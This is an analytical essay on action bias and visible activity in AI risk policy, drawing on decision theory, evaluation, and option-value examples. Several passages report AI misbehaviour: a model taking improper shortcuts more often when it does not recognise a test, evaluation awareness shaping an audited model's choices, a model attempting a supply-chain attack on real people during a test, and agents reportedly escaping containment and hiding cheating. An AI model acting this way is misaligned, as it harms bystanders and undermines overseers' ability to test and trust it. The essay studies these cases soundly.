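# Action bias in responses to AI risk, and visible activity mistaken for risk reduction

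## What action bias is and how visible activity differs from risk reduction

Action bias is a tendency to act when waiting, or doing less, would give a better expected result. Omission bias is the opposite tendency, to prefer harm from not acting over equal or smaller harm from acting. Psychologists and economists have studied both mainly in individuals, but the question also arises for institutions that face a new and poorly understood danger, such as artificial intelligence (AI). Companies, funders and governments now run many AI safety programs. Some critics suspect that these institutions choose measures because doing something looks better than waiting, and that the public then mistakes the activity for a reduction in risk. Others think the same institutions do far too little. Both complaints may be right about different measures, and testing either one requires a way to trace a measure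 from its funding to the harm it prevents.

### When a liking for action becomes a bias

Patt and Zeckhauser (2000), in *Action Bias and Environmental Decisions*, note that people like to act, often for good reasons. Many everyday problems get worse when nobody attends to them, and people usually learn from trying something. They argue that this preference becomes a bias when people carry it over to situations where those reasons do not apply. They looked for such cases with surveys about hypothetical environmental decisions.

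In *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality*, Baron and Ritov (2004) found omission bias in new data. They concluded that it depends largely on whether a person causes harm directly or indirectly, and less on whether the person acts. Some of their subjects showed action bias instead. It is therefore unsafe to assume either bias in a particular person, let alone in a company or a ministry.

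Both terms depend on a standard for the right choice. The usual standard is to rank options by their expected consequences, weighting each possible result by its probability. Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) pointed out that all existing theories of rational choice ranked options this way, so that in self-interested decisions, whether an option is an act or an omission makes no difference in itself. In moral decisions, however, some philosophers hold that certain harmful acts are worse than certain harmful omissions. People who hold this view will count fewer refusals to act as errors.

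A measure's risk reduction is R = H₀ − H₁, where H₀ is the expected harm without the measure and H₁ is the expected harm with it, including any harm the measure itself causes. Taking the measure is better than waiting when R is larger than C, which covers the measure's other downsides, such as money spent and benefits lost.

A hypothetical example illustrates both errors. Suppose an accident that would do $10 billion of damage has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, so H₀ is $10 million a year. A safeguard halves that chance but causes mishaps that do $1 million of damage a year, so H₁ is $6 million and R is $4 million. If the safeguard costs $2 million a year, it is worth buying, and an official who rejects it to avoid causing the mishaps shows omission bias. If it costs $8 million a year, it isn't worth buying, and an official who buys it anyway because waiting feels negligent shows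 action bias. An official who strongly prefers action would buy it at either price, and would be right to do so at $2 million.

The comparison uses what people could know when they chose. Neither an accident after a decision to wait nor a quiet year after a new rule proves whether the choice was right. Patt and Zeckhauser, in *Behavioral Perceptions and Policies Toward the Environment*, cite the investor Warren Buffett's view that the best training for real decisions is the card game bridge, in which a successful player learns over time to tell good strategies from good outcomes. Rare dangers give people too few cases to learn from in this way.

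An institution that waits may sit idle and learn nothing, or it may hold off on a rule while it collects incident reports, pays for research and decides in advance which findings would make it act. Patt and Zeckhauser describe a related approach, adaptive management, in which decision-makers start small and adjust. For example, a fishery manager who does not know which kind of ladder salmon will climb past a dam tries preliminary designs, watches the fish and quickly changes any that work poorly. But people dislike changing course, and organizations rarely reward anyone for admitting that an earlier estimate was wrong. Watching can also go on too long. As catches rise, a fish stock may shrink slowly until it reaches a threshold and then collapse, and managers who have never crossed that threshold may not recognize it in time.

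### Who acts on AI risk, and why the worst harms are hard to count

AI companies test their models for dangerous abilities, train them to refuse harmful requests and watch for misuse after release. Many also publish a safety framework, a policy that links dangerous capabilities in a model to the safeguards the company will apply. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Governments pass laws, and some run their own research bodies. Britain set up its AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023, and it has since studied more than 30 of the most advanced systems, according to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Public and private funders pay for research, and Singapore convened a scientific meeting in May 2026 partly to draw more of their money into AI safety, according to the *Singapore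 Consensus 2026*.

Bengio's team sorts the harms into malicious use, such as fraud, cyberattacks and help with weapons; malfunctions, which range from false information to a loss of human control; and systemic risks, such as damage to the labor market or to people's ability to make their own choices. Some of these harms already happen often. Criminals use AI for scams and blackmail, although there is little systematic data on how often. There is no series of past cases to count for the most severe harms, and the evidence about them comes from modeling exercises, laboratory studies and theoretical analysis.

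Even a severe danger with a known probability would be hard to track. In the invented example above, the probability of a decade without an accident is about 99.0% with no safeguard and 99.5% with it, so ten years without an accident are almost no evidence of whether the safeguard works.

People who want to know whether a measure works turn to a proxy, something measurable that stands in for the harm they care about. Examples are the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and its score on a safety benchmark (a standard set of test questions). Proxies don't always track the harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study of language models that developers had tuned to sound warm. These models were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or offering unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores were similar to those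 of more reliable models.

### The chain from input to risk reduction

Development-aid agencies faced this problem long before AI companies did, because a ministry can count the wells it dug much more easily than the illnesses it prevented. Much of the vocabulary for it appears in the *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (2024), published by the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. The table applies that vocabulary to one AI measure, a company's pre-release test of a new model for dangerous abilities.

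| Stage | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What goes into the measure | Researchers, computing power, time with the model |
| Output | What the program produces | Test results and a written report |
| Changed behavior | What someone does differently because of the output | The company delays the release or adds a safeguard |
| Outcome | What changes in the world | Fewer or less severe incidents with the model |
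| Risk reduction | The fall in expected harm, compared with the counterfactual | Less expected harm from all sources taken together |

The counterfactual is what would have happened without the measure. Evaluators can estimate it with a control group that does not receive the measure or, failing that, with a reasoned hypothetical. The OECD glossary counts many changes in behavior as outcomes. For AI, it helps to separate changes in behavior from changes in incidents, since a company may change its conduct a good deal without affecting incidents. Outputs are attractive to report because the team that runs a program controls them and can take credit for them. In older OECD working definitions, from 2000, efficiency concerns the step from input to output and effectiveness the step from output to outcome, so a program can be very efficient at producing reports that have no effect.

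A company may spend a great deal on testing and still get poor tests. The tests may leave out relevant abilities, cover too narrow a range of conditions, or examine parts of a system separately when the dangerous behavior comes from their combination, according to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026). Barnett and Thiergart (2024) describe a deeper limit in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. A model that completes a dangerous task can do at least that much, but when a model fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found the right way to draw it out. Tests can therefore establish a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not the upper bound needed for reassurance.

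Models may also behave differently when they can tell that they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reports an experiment with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. On a task that tempted the model to take an improper shortcut, it did so in 34% of runs. The share fell to 7% when the instructions opened with a sentence stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same sentence made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% against 53%). The work took a couple of days and covers one task, and peralice describes it as tentative. If the pattern holds more widely, tests that the model can recognize will understate how often it takes shortcuts in ordinary use.

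The results must then inform a decision, and this step can also fail. Staff may misread what a capability means, or managers may understand an accurate result and override it for other reasons. Some results are also hard to use. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses figures that Anthropic published on Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of automated audit transcripts, internal signs that the model took the situation for a test appeared to have shaped a real choice. Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how far this changed the model's behavior, so readers cannot tell how much to discount the reassuring results. Risk management standards require organizations to record, communicate and review their assessments, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports little guidance on how to build the results into a safety case, a structured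 argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use.

Test results do sometimes change how a model is released. In 2025, several developers could not rule out, after testing, that their new models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons, and they released the models with additional safeguards. An unchanged release does not prove that a company ignores its test results, since the company may have been ready to act on a bad result and found none.

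A company can also change its behavior without changing outcomes. After it adds a safeguard, users can sometimes still get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps. And a model that was safe enough under restricted access can present other risks once the company connects it to more powerful tools or offers it to different users.

The last link is the easiest to overlook. If incidents with the model fall, attackers may have moved to a competitor's model, which improves the company's record but leaves total harm unchanged. Incidents might also have fallen without the measure. And the measure itself may cause harm. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity test, the model Claude Mythos 5 attempted a software supply-chain attack on real people who were not part of the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues,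 2026) describes later simulated replications in which the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. Such testing may well prevent more harm than it risks, but the harm it risks should be counted in H₁.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

Critics of a safety measure often conflate three claims: that it is visible, that it has little effect, and that someone chose it for appearances. They sometimes call the measure "security theater", meaning that it makes people feel safer without making them much safer. Any one of the three claims can be true while the others are false.

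A critic can easily show that a measure is visible to outsiders, for example by pointing to a framework that a company published or a law that a parliament passed.

To show that a measure has little effect, a critic needs a comparison with what would have happened without it, or good evidence that a particular link in the chain has broken. A lack of evidence that the measure works is not enough. Bengio's team found that evidence on the real-world effectiveness of AI risk management remains limited, in part because incident reporting and monitoring are lacking. The effect is therefore unknown and could turn out to be large or zero. The International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025) describes the implementation of safety frameworks as sometimes mixed. This finding bears on whether companies changed their behavior, which is still two links away from risk.

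The claim that people chose a measure for its looks is about their motives. Useful evidence would cover what they believed about their options at the time, whether they passed over a less visible measure that they expected to work better, and whether they choose differently when no outsider is watching. Poor results are weak evidence of this motive, since sincere people often pick measures that fail. Research on workplace safety comes closer to the evidence needed. *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* (Provan, Rae and Dekker, 2019) found that safety professionals concentrated on administrative, demonstrated and social work and often could not state an objective for their tasks. This could reflect a concern with appearances, but it could also reflect habit or obedience to a rule that somebody else wrote.

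A company that picks a showy measure to please regulators may be rationally serving its own interests while leaving other people worse off. Showing that an institution wanted to look good therefore does not prove action bias. Patt and Zeckhauser exclude such incentives from their definition of the bias.

Work that is partly for show can still do some good. In *Safety work versus the safety of work*, Rae and Provan (2019) distinguish "safety work", the activities an organization uses to manage safety, from the "safety of work", the prevention of injury. They argue that safety work is primarily a performance, and that organizations offer evidence of it in place of evidence about injuries, which is extremely hard to get. But they allow that safety work may also prevent some injuries, and they argue that without it organizations could not persuade stakeholders that they were doing enough, and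 so could not carry on their main business. Their model of workplaces is theoretical and does not show how much any particular activity achieves.

Some measures need to be visible to work. Several AI developers run bug bounties, which reward outsiders for finding and reporting vulnerabilities, so outsiders have to know about them. Other measures may work just as well when outsiders can't see them. For example, researchers have shown that filtering a model's training data can keep it from acquiring knowledge about biological threats. Companies usually disclose little about their training data, so a company could filter its data thoroughly and outsiders might never find out.

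## Why organizations may prefer measures that can be seen

A developer that filters its training data without announcing it may reduce risk and get no credit, while a competitor may get credit for publishing a policy that changes nothing. Researchers have proposed several reasons why leaders and organizations might respond by favoring visible measures, sometimes without realizing it. These theories were developed for governments, schools and workplaces, so they may not apply to AI. Other research, especially on natural disasters, gives reasons to expect too little action.

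### Acting in order to look skilled

Fox and Stephenson (2011), in *Judicial Review as a Response to Political Posturing*, built a mathematical model of leaders who take bold steps to appear competent. A leader either carries on as usual or takes an extraordinary step, such as imposing price controls. The extraordinary step is usually unwise. Skilled leaders know whether it is right this time, while unskilled leaders know only how often it is right in general. Voters see the leader's choice but not its result before the next election, and they tend to reelect leaders who seem skilled.

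Suppose that half of all leaders are skilled and that acting is right 30% of the time. Unskilled leaders would serve the public best by always waiting, since waiting is right the other 70% of the time. But then only skilled leaders would act, and voters would know that anyone who acted was skilled. Skilled leaders who rightly waited would make up 35% of all leaders and unskilled leaders 50%, so voters would put the chance that a waiting leader was skilled at 35/85, or 41%. An unskilled leader could raise that estimate from 41% to 100% by acting.

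Unskilled leaders therefore start to imitate skilled ones, and the more they do so, the weaker an act becomes as evidence of skill. If they act with probability π, voters will estimate the chance that a leader is skilled at 0.3/(0.3 + π) after an act and at 0.7/(1.7 − π) after a wait. The two estimates are equal when π is 0.3. If leaders care only about reelection, this is the equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing course. Unskilled leaders then act at random 30% of the time, so 70% of their acts are mistaken and they make the right choice in only 58% of cases. Voters also can no longer identify skilled leaders by whether they act, because skilled and unskilled leaders now act equally often.

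Leaders imitate less when they also care about good policy. In this example, if the chance of reelection equals voters' estimate of the leader's skill, imitation stops once good policy makes up about 60% of what the leader cares about.

Imitation also becomes less attractive if voters can see results. Suppose they always learn before the election whether an act was right. If unskilled leaders normally wait, one who acts has a 30% chance of convincing voters that he is certainly skilled and a 70% chance of convincing them that he is certainly unskilled. On average, voters then assign him a 30% probability of being skilled, compared with 41% if he waits, so no unskilled leader acts. If voters learn the results of only half of all acts, unskilled leaders act about 16% of the time.

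When voters always learn whether waiting was a mistake but never learn whether action was needed, unskilled leaders act 39% of the time, more than when voters see no results. AI policy may resemble this case, because an accident after a government declined to act would be obvious, but it might be impossible to tell whether a law had prevented one.

The model can also predict too little action. If acting were right 70% of the time, unskilled leaders would do best by always acting, but waiting would then become the sign of skill, and they would wait too often. Fox and Stephenson note that leaders can be too timid when voters take an unexpected initiative as a sign of incompetence. The model therefore predicts excessive action on AI only if most of the bold measures on offer are unwise, and predicts too little if most of them are worth taking.

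If concern for reputation drives responses to AI risk, poorly informed officials and executives will take bold steps about as often as well-informed ones, and more often when an election or a funding decision is near. Reputation would be a poor explanation if they acted just as often when no such decision was near, or when no outsider could see them act.

Independent review does not always solve the problem. In the model, a leader's reputation suffers when a judge strikes down their policy, which discourages posturing. But the ruling also spares the leader the consequences of a bad policy, which encourages it. A legislator might vote for a sweeping AI law and count on the courts to remove the worst parts. In one of Fox and Stephenson's numerical examples, a judge who is barely more accurate than a coin toss always defers to the leader. When the judge's accuracy rises to 70%, the judge starts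 to intervene, unskilled leaders act 15% of the time instead of 12%, and the share of correct policies falls very slightly.

### Avoiding blame

Leaders may care more about escaping blame than winning credit. In *The Blame Game* (2011), the political scientist Christopher Hood describes three ways officials avoid blame: shaping how people see a failure, handing responsibility to somebody else, or choosing policies and procedures that leave little to blame them for.

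In 2020, Allan McConnell, another political scientist, described "placebo policies", which do not address the deeper causes of a problem. Governments adopt them partly to show that they have a policy in place. McConnell argues that governments tend to do this in a "policy trap", when people expect more of them than they can deliver. Doing nothing would look negligent, and a placebo is often the least risky option. His main example is the British government's appointment of a "Drugs Tsar" in 1998. A single case cannot show how common such policies are.

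AI could easily create policy traps, since many governments face demands to control a technology that companies in other countries build. McConnell's theory suggests that governments with little capacity and under strong public pressure will favor new offices, strategies and advisory bodies that lack the budget or powers to change much. If such governments adopted enforceable measures as often as more capable ones did, that would be evidence against the theory. A weak measure alone doesn't confirm it, because a government with no stronger option may sensibly take a small step that does a little good.

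Reassurance may have value of its own. *Punishment as Placebo* (2025) asks whether crime policies that fail to reduce crime might still be valuable because they reassure people. That is plausible when people fear a danger more than they should. But people who feel reassured about an AI system may rely on it more, so a measure with no direct effect could increase the expected harm.

AI also offers a new way to shift responsibility. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that companies could evade blame by attributing failures to their AI "agent". Tech Policy Press' *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI* describes a similar case that involved no company statement. After a scandal over images that xAI's chatbot Grok had generated, a user asked Grok for a "heartfelt apology". Grok produced one that mentioned a failure in safeguards and a review by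 xAI, and some headlines treated it as news. Grok had no way to investigate what had gone wrong. The episode shows how easily an apology can appear before anyone responsible has explained the failure, though it does not show that xAI tried to avoid blame.

### Formal structures that leave daily work unchanged

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, tried to explain why so many organizations have elaborate departments, programs and rules that do not govern their actual work. They argued that laws, professions and public opinion create shared ideas of what a responsible organization has. Organizations that adopt the expected structures get money and support more easily, and those that do not may face accusations of negligence. Meyer and Rowan give the example of No Smoking signs, which an organization needs to avoid such accusations whether or not anyone enforces them.

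Structures that satisfy outsiders often get in the way of efficient work. Organizations deal with this by decoupling, which means keeping the formal structure but letting daily work go on separately. They inspect and evaluate less, and rely on confidence and good faith. This doesn't require any intent to deceive, because managers may sincerely believe that the safety department is taking care of safety without knowing exactly what it does.

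Meyer and Rowan expect rules and practice to be loosely connected mainly where outsiders find the results hard to judge. A customer can inspect a car, and a court can hold its maker liable, but it is much harder to establish that a school has taught a graduate badly. AI companies may combine both situations. Customers quickly notice if a model writes poor code, whereas almost nobody can see whether a safety team has made a catastrophe less likely. The theory therefore predicts a looser connection in safety than in product development.

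The theory also predicts that companies will adopt similar-looking safety structures without changing their release decisions much. The similarity alone would be weak evidence of decoupling, since companies also copy methods that work. Pledges can show what a company promised, but testing for decoupling requires records of what staff did afterward. If safety teams regularly delayed releases or secured costly changes, including in cases outsiders would never have heard about, the structures would not be decoupled from the work. Meyer and Rowan support their theory with examples rather than measurements, so they don't estimate how often decoupling occurs.

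Powerful organizations can also influence the expectations they have to meet. Meyer and Rowan observe that car manufacturers try to shape the legal standards for a satisfactory car. Similarly, an AI company whose existing safety policy became the model for a law could comply with it without changing anything.

### Safety work that cannot find the problem

People can also gain false confidence from work that they take seriously. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, use "probative blindness" to describe safety activities that give assurance even where it is unwarranted. The main problem is that the activity could not have revealed the danger.

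Suppose engineers think there is a 10% chance that a new model has a particular dangerous ability. They run a test that detects the ability 80% of the time when it is present and never gives a false alarm, and the test finds nothing. The chance falls to about 2%. If the test could not detect the ability at all, the chance would still be 10%. In both cases the engineers could truthfully report that they had tested the model and found nothing, and a reader who did not know how sensitive the test was would have no reason to trust one report more than the other.

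Rae and Alexander found probative blindness both in accidents and in everyday safety work. The loss of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, illustrates how such false assurance can arise. The Ministry of Defence outsourced the aircraft's safety case in 2004 and 2005. According to Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who had led the official review of the accident, the contractors produced a large amount of paper that concluded the aircraft was safe but missed obvious risks. In September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refueling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave described a culture of "paper safety" and argued that safety cases had become dangerous because they gave people a false sense of security. Accident reviews cannot show how common the problem is, because few people examine equally poor safety cases for aircraft that never crash.

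For AI, probative blindness would mean that audits give favorable results whether or not a model is dangerous. Researchers can test this fairly directly by planting a known flaw in a model and checking whether auditors who haven't been told about it find it. A high detection rate would be strong evidence against probative blindness for that kind of flaw, but not for flaws that nobody has thought to plant.

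Safety staff may also do visible work because that is what their organization lets them do. Rae and Provan's distinction between safety work and the safety of work helps to explain this. The blog post *Smoke Screen Safety* lists their four kinds of safety work. Social work affirms that the organization values safety, demonstrated work proves safety to outsiders, administrative work sets and follows rules, and physical work changes the workplace. The post criticizes the scheme for leaving out helping people to tackle risk, which the post's author regards as the point of safety.

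Provan and colleagues found that organizational obstacles made it hard for safety professionals to do physical safety work, and that line managers' objectives took priority over the professionals' advice. A professional in that position can write a procedure without meeting objections, but has to persuade production managers to replace a machine.

The same could happen in an AI company, where a safety report may barely affect the product team's work, while a change to the model may delay a launch. If so, safety staff with little authority would probably spend more of their time on documents, and less on changing models, training data or access rules, than those with more authority. Researchers could test this with time records. The analogy may be weak, though, because many AI safety staff are engineers who work directly on the models.

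### Safety theater in human-like AI

Maeda and Buening (2026), in *Safety Theater in Anthropomorphic AI*, argue that some safety measures may make matters worse. They study the harms that can develop as users become attached to AI products that behave like people. The prevailing approach to AI safety treats these harms as malfunctions or user errors, and responds with technical adjustments and disclosures. Maeda and Buening think this misses the cause. Human-like features encourage attachment and keep users engaged, which lets companies get more value from them. In their view, the harm is an intensified form of the use the company intended and builds up as attachment grows, a process they call "harm creep".

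Efforts to make a chatbot safer often reinforce its "value-aligned" personality. According to Maeda and Buening, that personality supports attachment, so these efforts may worsen the harm while shifting responsibility to users. This goes beyond security theater in the usual sense, because the efforts would increase risk.

The argument is mainly conceptual, but researchers could test it by randomly assigning new users to chatbots with or without the safety-trained personality and following them for several months. If users of the safety-trained version suffered less harm and became no more attached, the central claim would fail for that product. If they suffered more harm, that would not show that the company had chosen the personality for appearances.

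### Why there may be too little action

The same dependence on what people notice can lead to neglect of prevention. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending with votes in about 3,100 US counties over the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Controlling for lasting differences between counties and for national conditions in each election, they estimated that raising relief spending in a county from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points of the county's vote. Spending on preparedness, such as flood control, had no detectable effect on votes.

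Healy and Malhotra nevertheless estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $7 of damage within a single election cycle and about $15 in total. The federal government spent an average of $195 million a year on preparedness, compared with $3.05 billion on relief. The estimates are averages for past projects, and the best project the government had passed over might have returned less. Even so, returns that high suggest the government was spending too little on preparedness.

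Voters may fail to reward preparedness because they cannot see the damage it prevents, or because the benefits often arrive after the responsible politician has left office. The delay does not seem to be the main explanation, since voters did not reward preparedness even when the government started and finished a project within one presidential term. The type of benefit mattered more. Voters rewarded relief that went directly to individuals but did not detectably reward collective relief, such as grants for clearing debris.

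People can see a crew clearing debris, so this last finding suggests that visibility alone may not win votes. That weakens the case for expecting too much visible action. Most AI safety measures benefit the public as a whole rather than sending money to particular people, so a politician who supports an AI law in the hope of an electoral reward may be disappointed, though the hope could still influence the politician's choice.

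*Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness* (Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, 2022) challenges the idea that voters do not care about prevention, reporting a national survey experiment in which the public was equally interested in preparedness and relief. Legislators typically believe that voters care more about relief, according to the 2035 Initiative's policy brief on the study, *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*. If so, politicians may neglect prevention because they misjudge the public. However, people give up nothing by supporting preparedness in a survey, and they may still not notice it when they vote. Theories of regret and social norms do not settle the question either, because they can predict too much action or too little, depending on whether people regard acting or waiting as normal.

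Applied to AI, Healy and Malhotra's results suggest that governments will spend too little on prevention before a serious accident and then spend generously on relief. Sustained spending on effective prevention without a recent accident would be evidence against this. Britain set up AISI before any AI catastrophe, which fits the prediction poorly. But a new national institute is highly visible, so it doesn't show that a government would pay for prevention that nobody could see. Funding for measures that attract little attention, such as maintaining secure computer systems or collecting reports of minor incidents, would be better evidence. If governments funded these as readily as they funded prominent institutes with similar expected benefits, neither neglect of prevention nor a preference for visible measures would explain their choices well.

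## When it is better to act and when to wait

A government that puts off a rule on AI may be neglecting a danger, or it may be sensibly waiting until it can write a better one. To tell these apart, economists use the idea of option value, the value of keeping a choice open until people know more. *Metis AI* (2026) traces the idea to Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, who argued in 1974 that waiting has this value when a decision is irreversible and its consequences are uncertain. In their field, environmental economics, the irreversible step might be flooding a valley for a dam. Simply comparing acting now with never acting leaves this value out.

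### A worked case

Suppose a threat has a 0.3 probability of being real and would cause a loss of 100 if it is. A measure available today uses up 10 and halves that loss. It saves 15 on average, for a net gain of 5, so it is better than doing nothing.

Suppose officials can instead study the threat for a year. By the end they will know whether it is real and will have a better measure, which also costs 10 but removes 90% of the loss. They will buy it only if the threat is real, and will then gain 90 − 10 = 80. The chance of this is 30%, so the plan is worth 0.3 × 80 = 24 if no harm comes during the year. If q is the chance that a real threat strikes during the year, the plan is worth 24(1 − q). Waiting therefore beats acting now unless q exceeds about 79%.

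Without early harm, waiting is worth 19 more than acting now. Of this, 7 comes from knowing whether the threat is real, which saves officials the cost of 10 in the 70% of cases where there is nothing to prevent. The other 12 comes from the better measure, which prevents an extra 40 of loss in the remaining 30%.

These numbers are biased toward waiting, since the study is free and settles the question within a year. If the study showed whether the threat was real but didn't produce a better measure, waiting would be worth only 12(1 − q), and acting now would be better once q passed 58%.

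### Waiting without study

If officials learn nothing during the year and still have only the original measure at the end, waiting has no advantage. At best they gain the same 5 a year later, and any chance of early harm leaves them worse off than if they had acted at once.

Businesses face a similar choice when they adopt new technology. According to *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a firm that runs a small pilot learns about its own needs and can still decide later whether to commit, whereas a firm that only waits stays flexible but builds no ability of its own. The paper also cites a warning that some delays are not real options. A real option requires a credible right to act later, a limit on how much can go wrong and a meaningful decision still to make. A ministry that puts off a rule without collecting evidence, or without the legal power to act on what it finds, does not meet these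 conditions. Doctors who practice watchful waiting, by contrast, keep examining the patient and can still provide treatment.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) applies similar reasoning to slowing AI development. In Gan's model, a company divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research, and the catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control. Each advance to a stronger model adds risk, and so does each month that an existing model is in use. A pause stops only the risk from advances. If the company does no safety research during the pause, it later faces the same risk from advances, in addition to the risk from the extra months of use.

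If the company does use the time for safety research, the benefit depends on how much protection the research provides, which nobody has measured. Gan considers a regulator who wants to cap the monthly risk without delaying development by more than 12 months, so that a rival does not catch up. In the main scenario, no policy can meet both limits if safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes. With somewhat higher productivity, a company could do safety research first and then develop its models at the usual pace. The probability of catastrophe would then be 8%, compared with 75% at full speed, and customers would lose 13% of the value of five years of services. These figures are based on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than data, so they illustrate the trade-off but do not predict the results of a real pause.

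In climate policy too, the choice between acting and waiting depends partly on how fast people learn compared with how fast harm occurs. According to *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), waiting can be best when people learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning and fast tipping points favor early action.

### Measures that can be reversed, lock in or produce evidence

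Officials can often act and study at the same time, for example by taking the weak measure now and replacing it with the better one if the threat proves real. The table compares this with the other plans.

| Plan | Value | Value if q is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Take the weak measure now and keep it | 5 | 5 |
| Wait without study, then take the weak measure | 5 − 12q | 2.6 |
| Wait and study, then buy the better measure if the threat is real | 24(1 − q) | 19.2 |
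| Take the weak measure now, study, and replace it if the threat is real | 14 − 9q | 12.2 |

Taking a replaceable measure is better than waiting when q exceeds 67%, compared with 79% for a permanent one. The threshold is still high because the replaceable measure costs as much as the one that replaces it. If it cost only 2 and still halved the loss, officials should add it whenever q exceeded 13%.

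A measure locks in when it is hard to replace, perhaps because changing it takes a new law. When q is 20%, the weak measure is worth 12.2 if officials can replace it and 5 if they cannot, so lock-in lowers its value by 7.2. An official who asks only whether the measure is better than nothing will miss this loss.

Other measures produce evidence. Suppose officials could study the threat only if a rule required companies to report incidents. Without the rule, their best plan would be to act now, for a gain of 5. With it, they could wait and study, for a gain of 19.2. The rule would be worth up to 14.2 even if it prevented no harm directly, but only if officials used the reports to decide what to do later.

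With AI, it also matters who is waiting. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) distinguish learning by doing, where people learn about a technology by scaling it up, from learning by waiting, where they hold it at its current scale and learn more as time passes. In their model nobody can undo scaling up, so a company that goes slowly can still stop if bad news arrives, though it gives up benefits if the news is good. They prove that an adjustable speed limit, which caps how far a company may scale up in each period, gives the best worst-case guarantee to regulators who do not know how the company learns or how far it ignores harm to others. They do not work out what the limit for AI should be.

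While a government waits without setting any limits, companies may take steps that nobody can reverse. For example, a developer that publishes an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, cannot recall it. Some of the rules the government might later choose will then no longer work.

### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, because AI capabilities change quickly while evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect and assess. If governments act too early, they may entrench ineffective or even harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm. The report makes no policy recommendations. In July 2026, a UN scientific panel similarly warned that governments may lose their chance to act while they wait for clear evidence, according to Xinhua's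 *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

In the worked case, acting too early risks lock-in, while waiting risks early harm. The choice is hardest for officials who think they must either adopt a permanent rule now or wait for proof. It is easier if they can adopt replaceable measures or pay for research. They also don't need proof to act. Suppose a year of study produces the better measure but leaves the probability of the threat at 0.3, and no harm has occurred. Adopting the measure would still bring an average net gain of 17, which an official who insisted on proof would forgo.

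Nobody has a reliable estimate of q for AI. In June 2026, Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments seems premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had taught people a great deal without causing significant harm. Three years without a disaster are only weak evidence about whether the call for a pause was reasonable.

By September 2026, Bengio was arguing in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* that governments must act now. He said that in recent months AI agents had escaped their containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide cheating. Incidents like these should make us think the threat is more likely to be real, and perhaps that it could strike sooner. If the probability that it is real rose from 0.3 to 0.5 in the worked case, acting now would be worth 15 and waiting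 40(1 − q), so waiting would be better only if q were below 62.5%. But people also learn from incidents which safeguards failed, and this helps them design the better measure.

### When a demand for proof delays needed rules

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue that setting too high a standard of proof for regulation can delay the rules that would produce the evidence. They were responding to calls for "evidence-based AI policy" from researchers, investors and politicians, including California governor Gavin Newsom, who vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024.

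In their view, the existing evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company worked on the problem but never published a report on it. Companies also have a legal reason not to write down what they find, because opponents in a lawsuit can use the documents against them. Researchers tend to neglect harms that are hard to measure, and there is no record of an unprecedented disaster until it happens. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine successful missions before the 1986 disaster, and this record contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings.

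Casper and colleagues point out that the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries used demands for more evidence to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress not to act on tobacco without reasonably positive evidence. In 1990 Fred Singer argued that climate science was too uncertain to justify drastic action. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped with its campaign of delay, later wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

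The worked case supports part of their argument. Suppose q is 20% and officials will buy the better measure only if the evidence meets a standard so strict that a real threat has a one-in-five chance of meeting it within the year. Waiting is then worth 3.8, less than the 5 from acting at once. Waiting is better only if that chance is at least 26%.

The precedents are less convincing as a guide to AI. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, so the doctor was asking Congress to discount strong evidence. When a danger is that well established, more study of whether it is real is worth little, and delay mostly adds harm. There is much less evidence about the most severe AI harms. Casper and colleagues also chose industries whose products turned out to be dangerous. Researchers would also have to count the cases in which the industry was right to learn how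 often a plea for more evidence is a delaying tactic. Another difference, Hiscott (2025) notes in *Smokescreen*, is that some leading figures in AI emphasize the risks of their own technology. She adds that a cynic might see this as a bid to make regulators depend on them.

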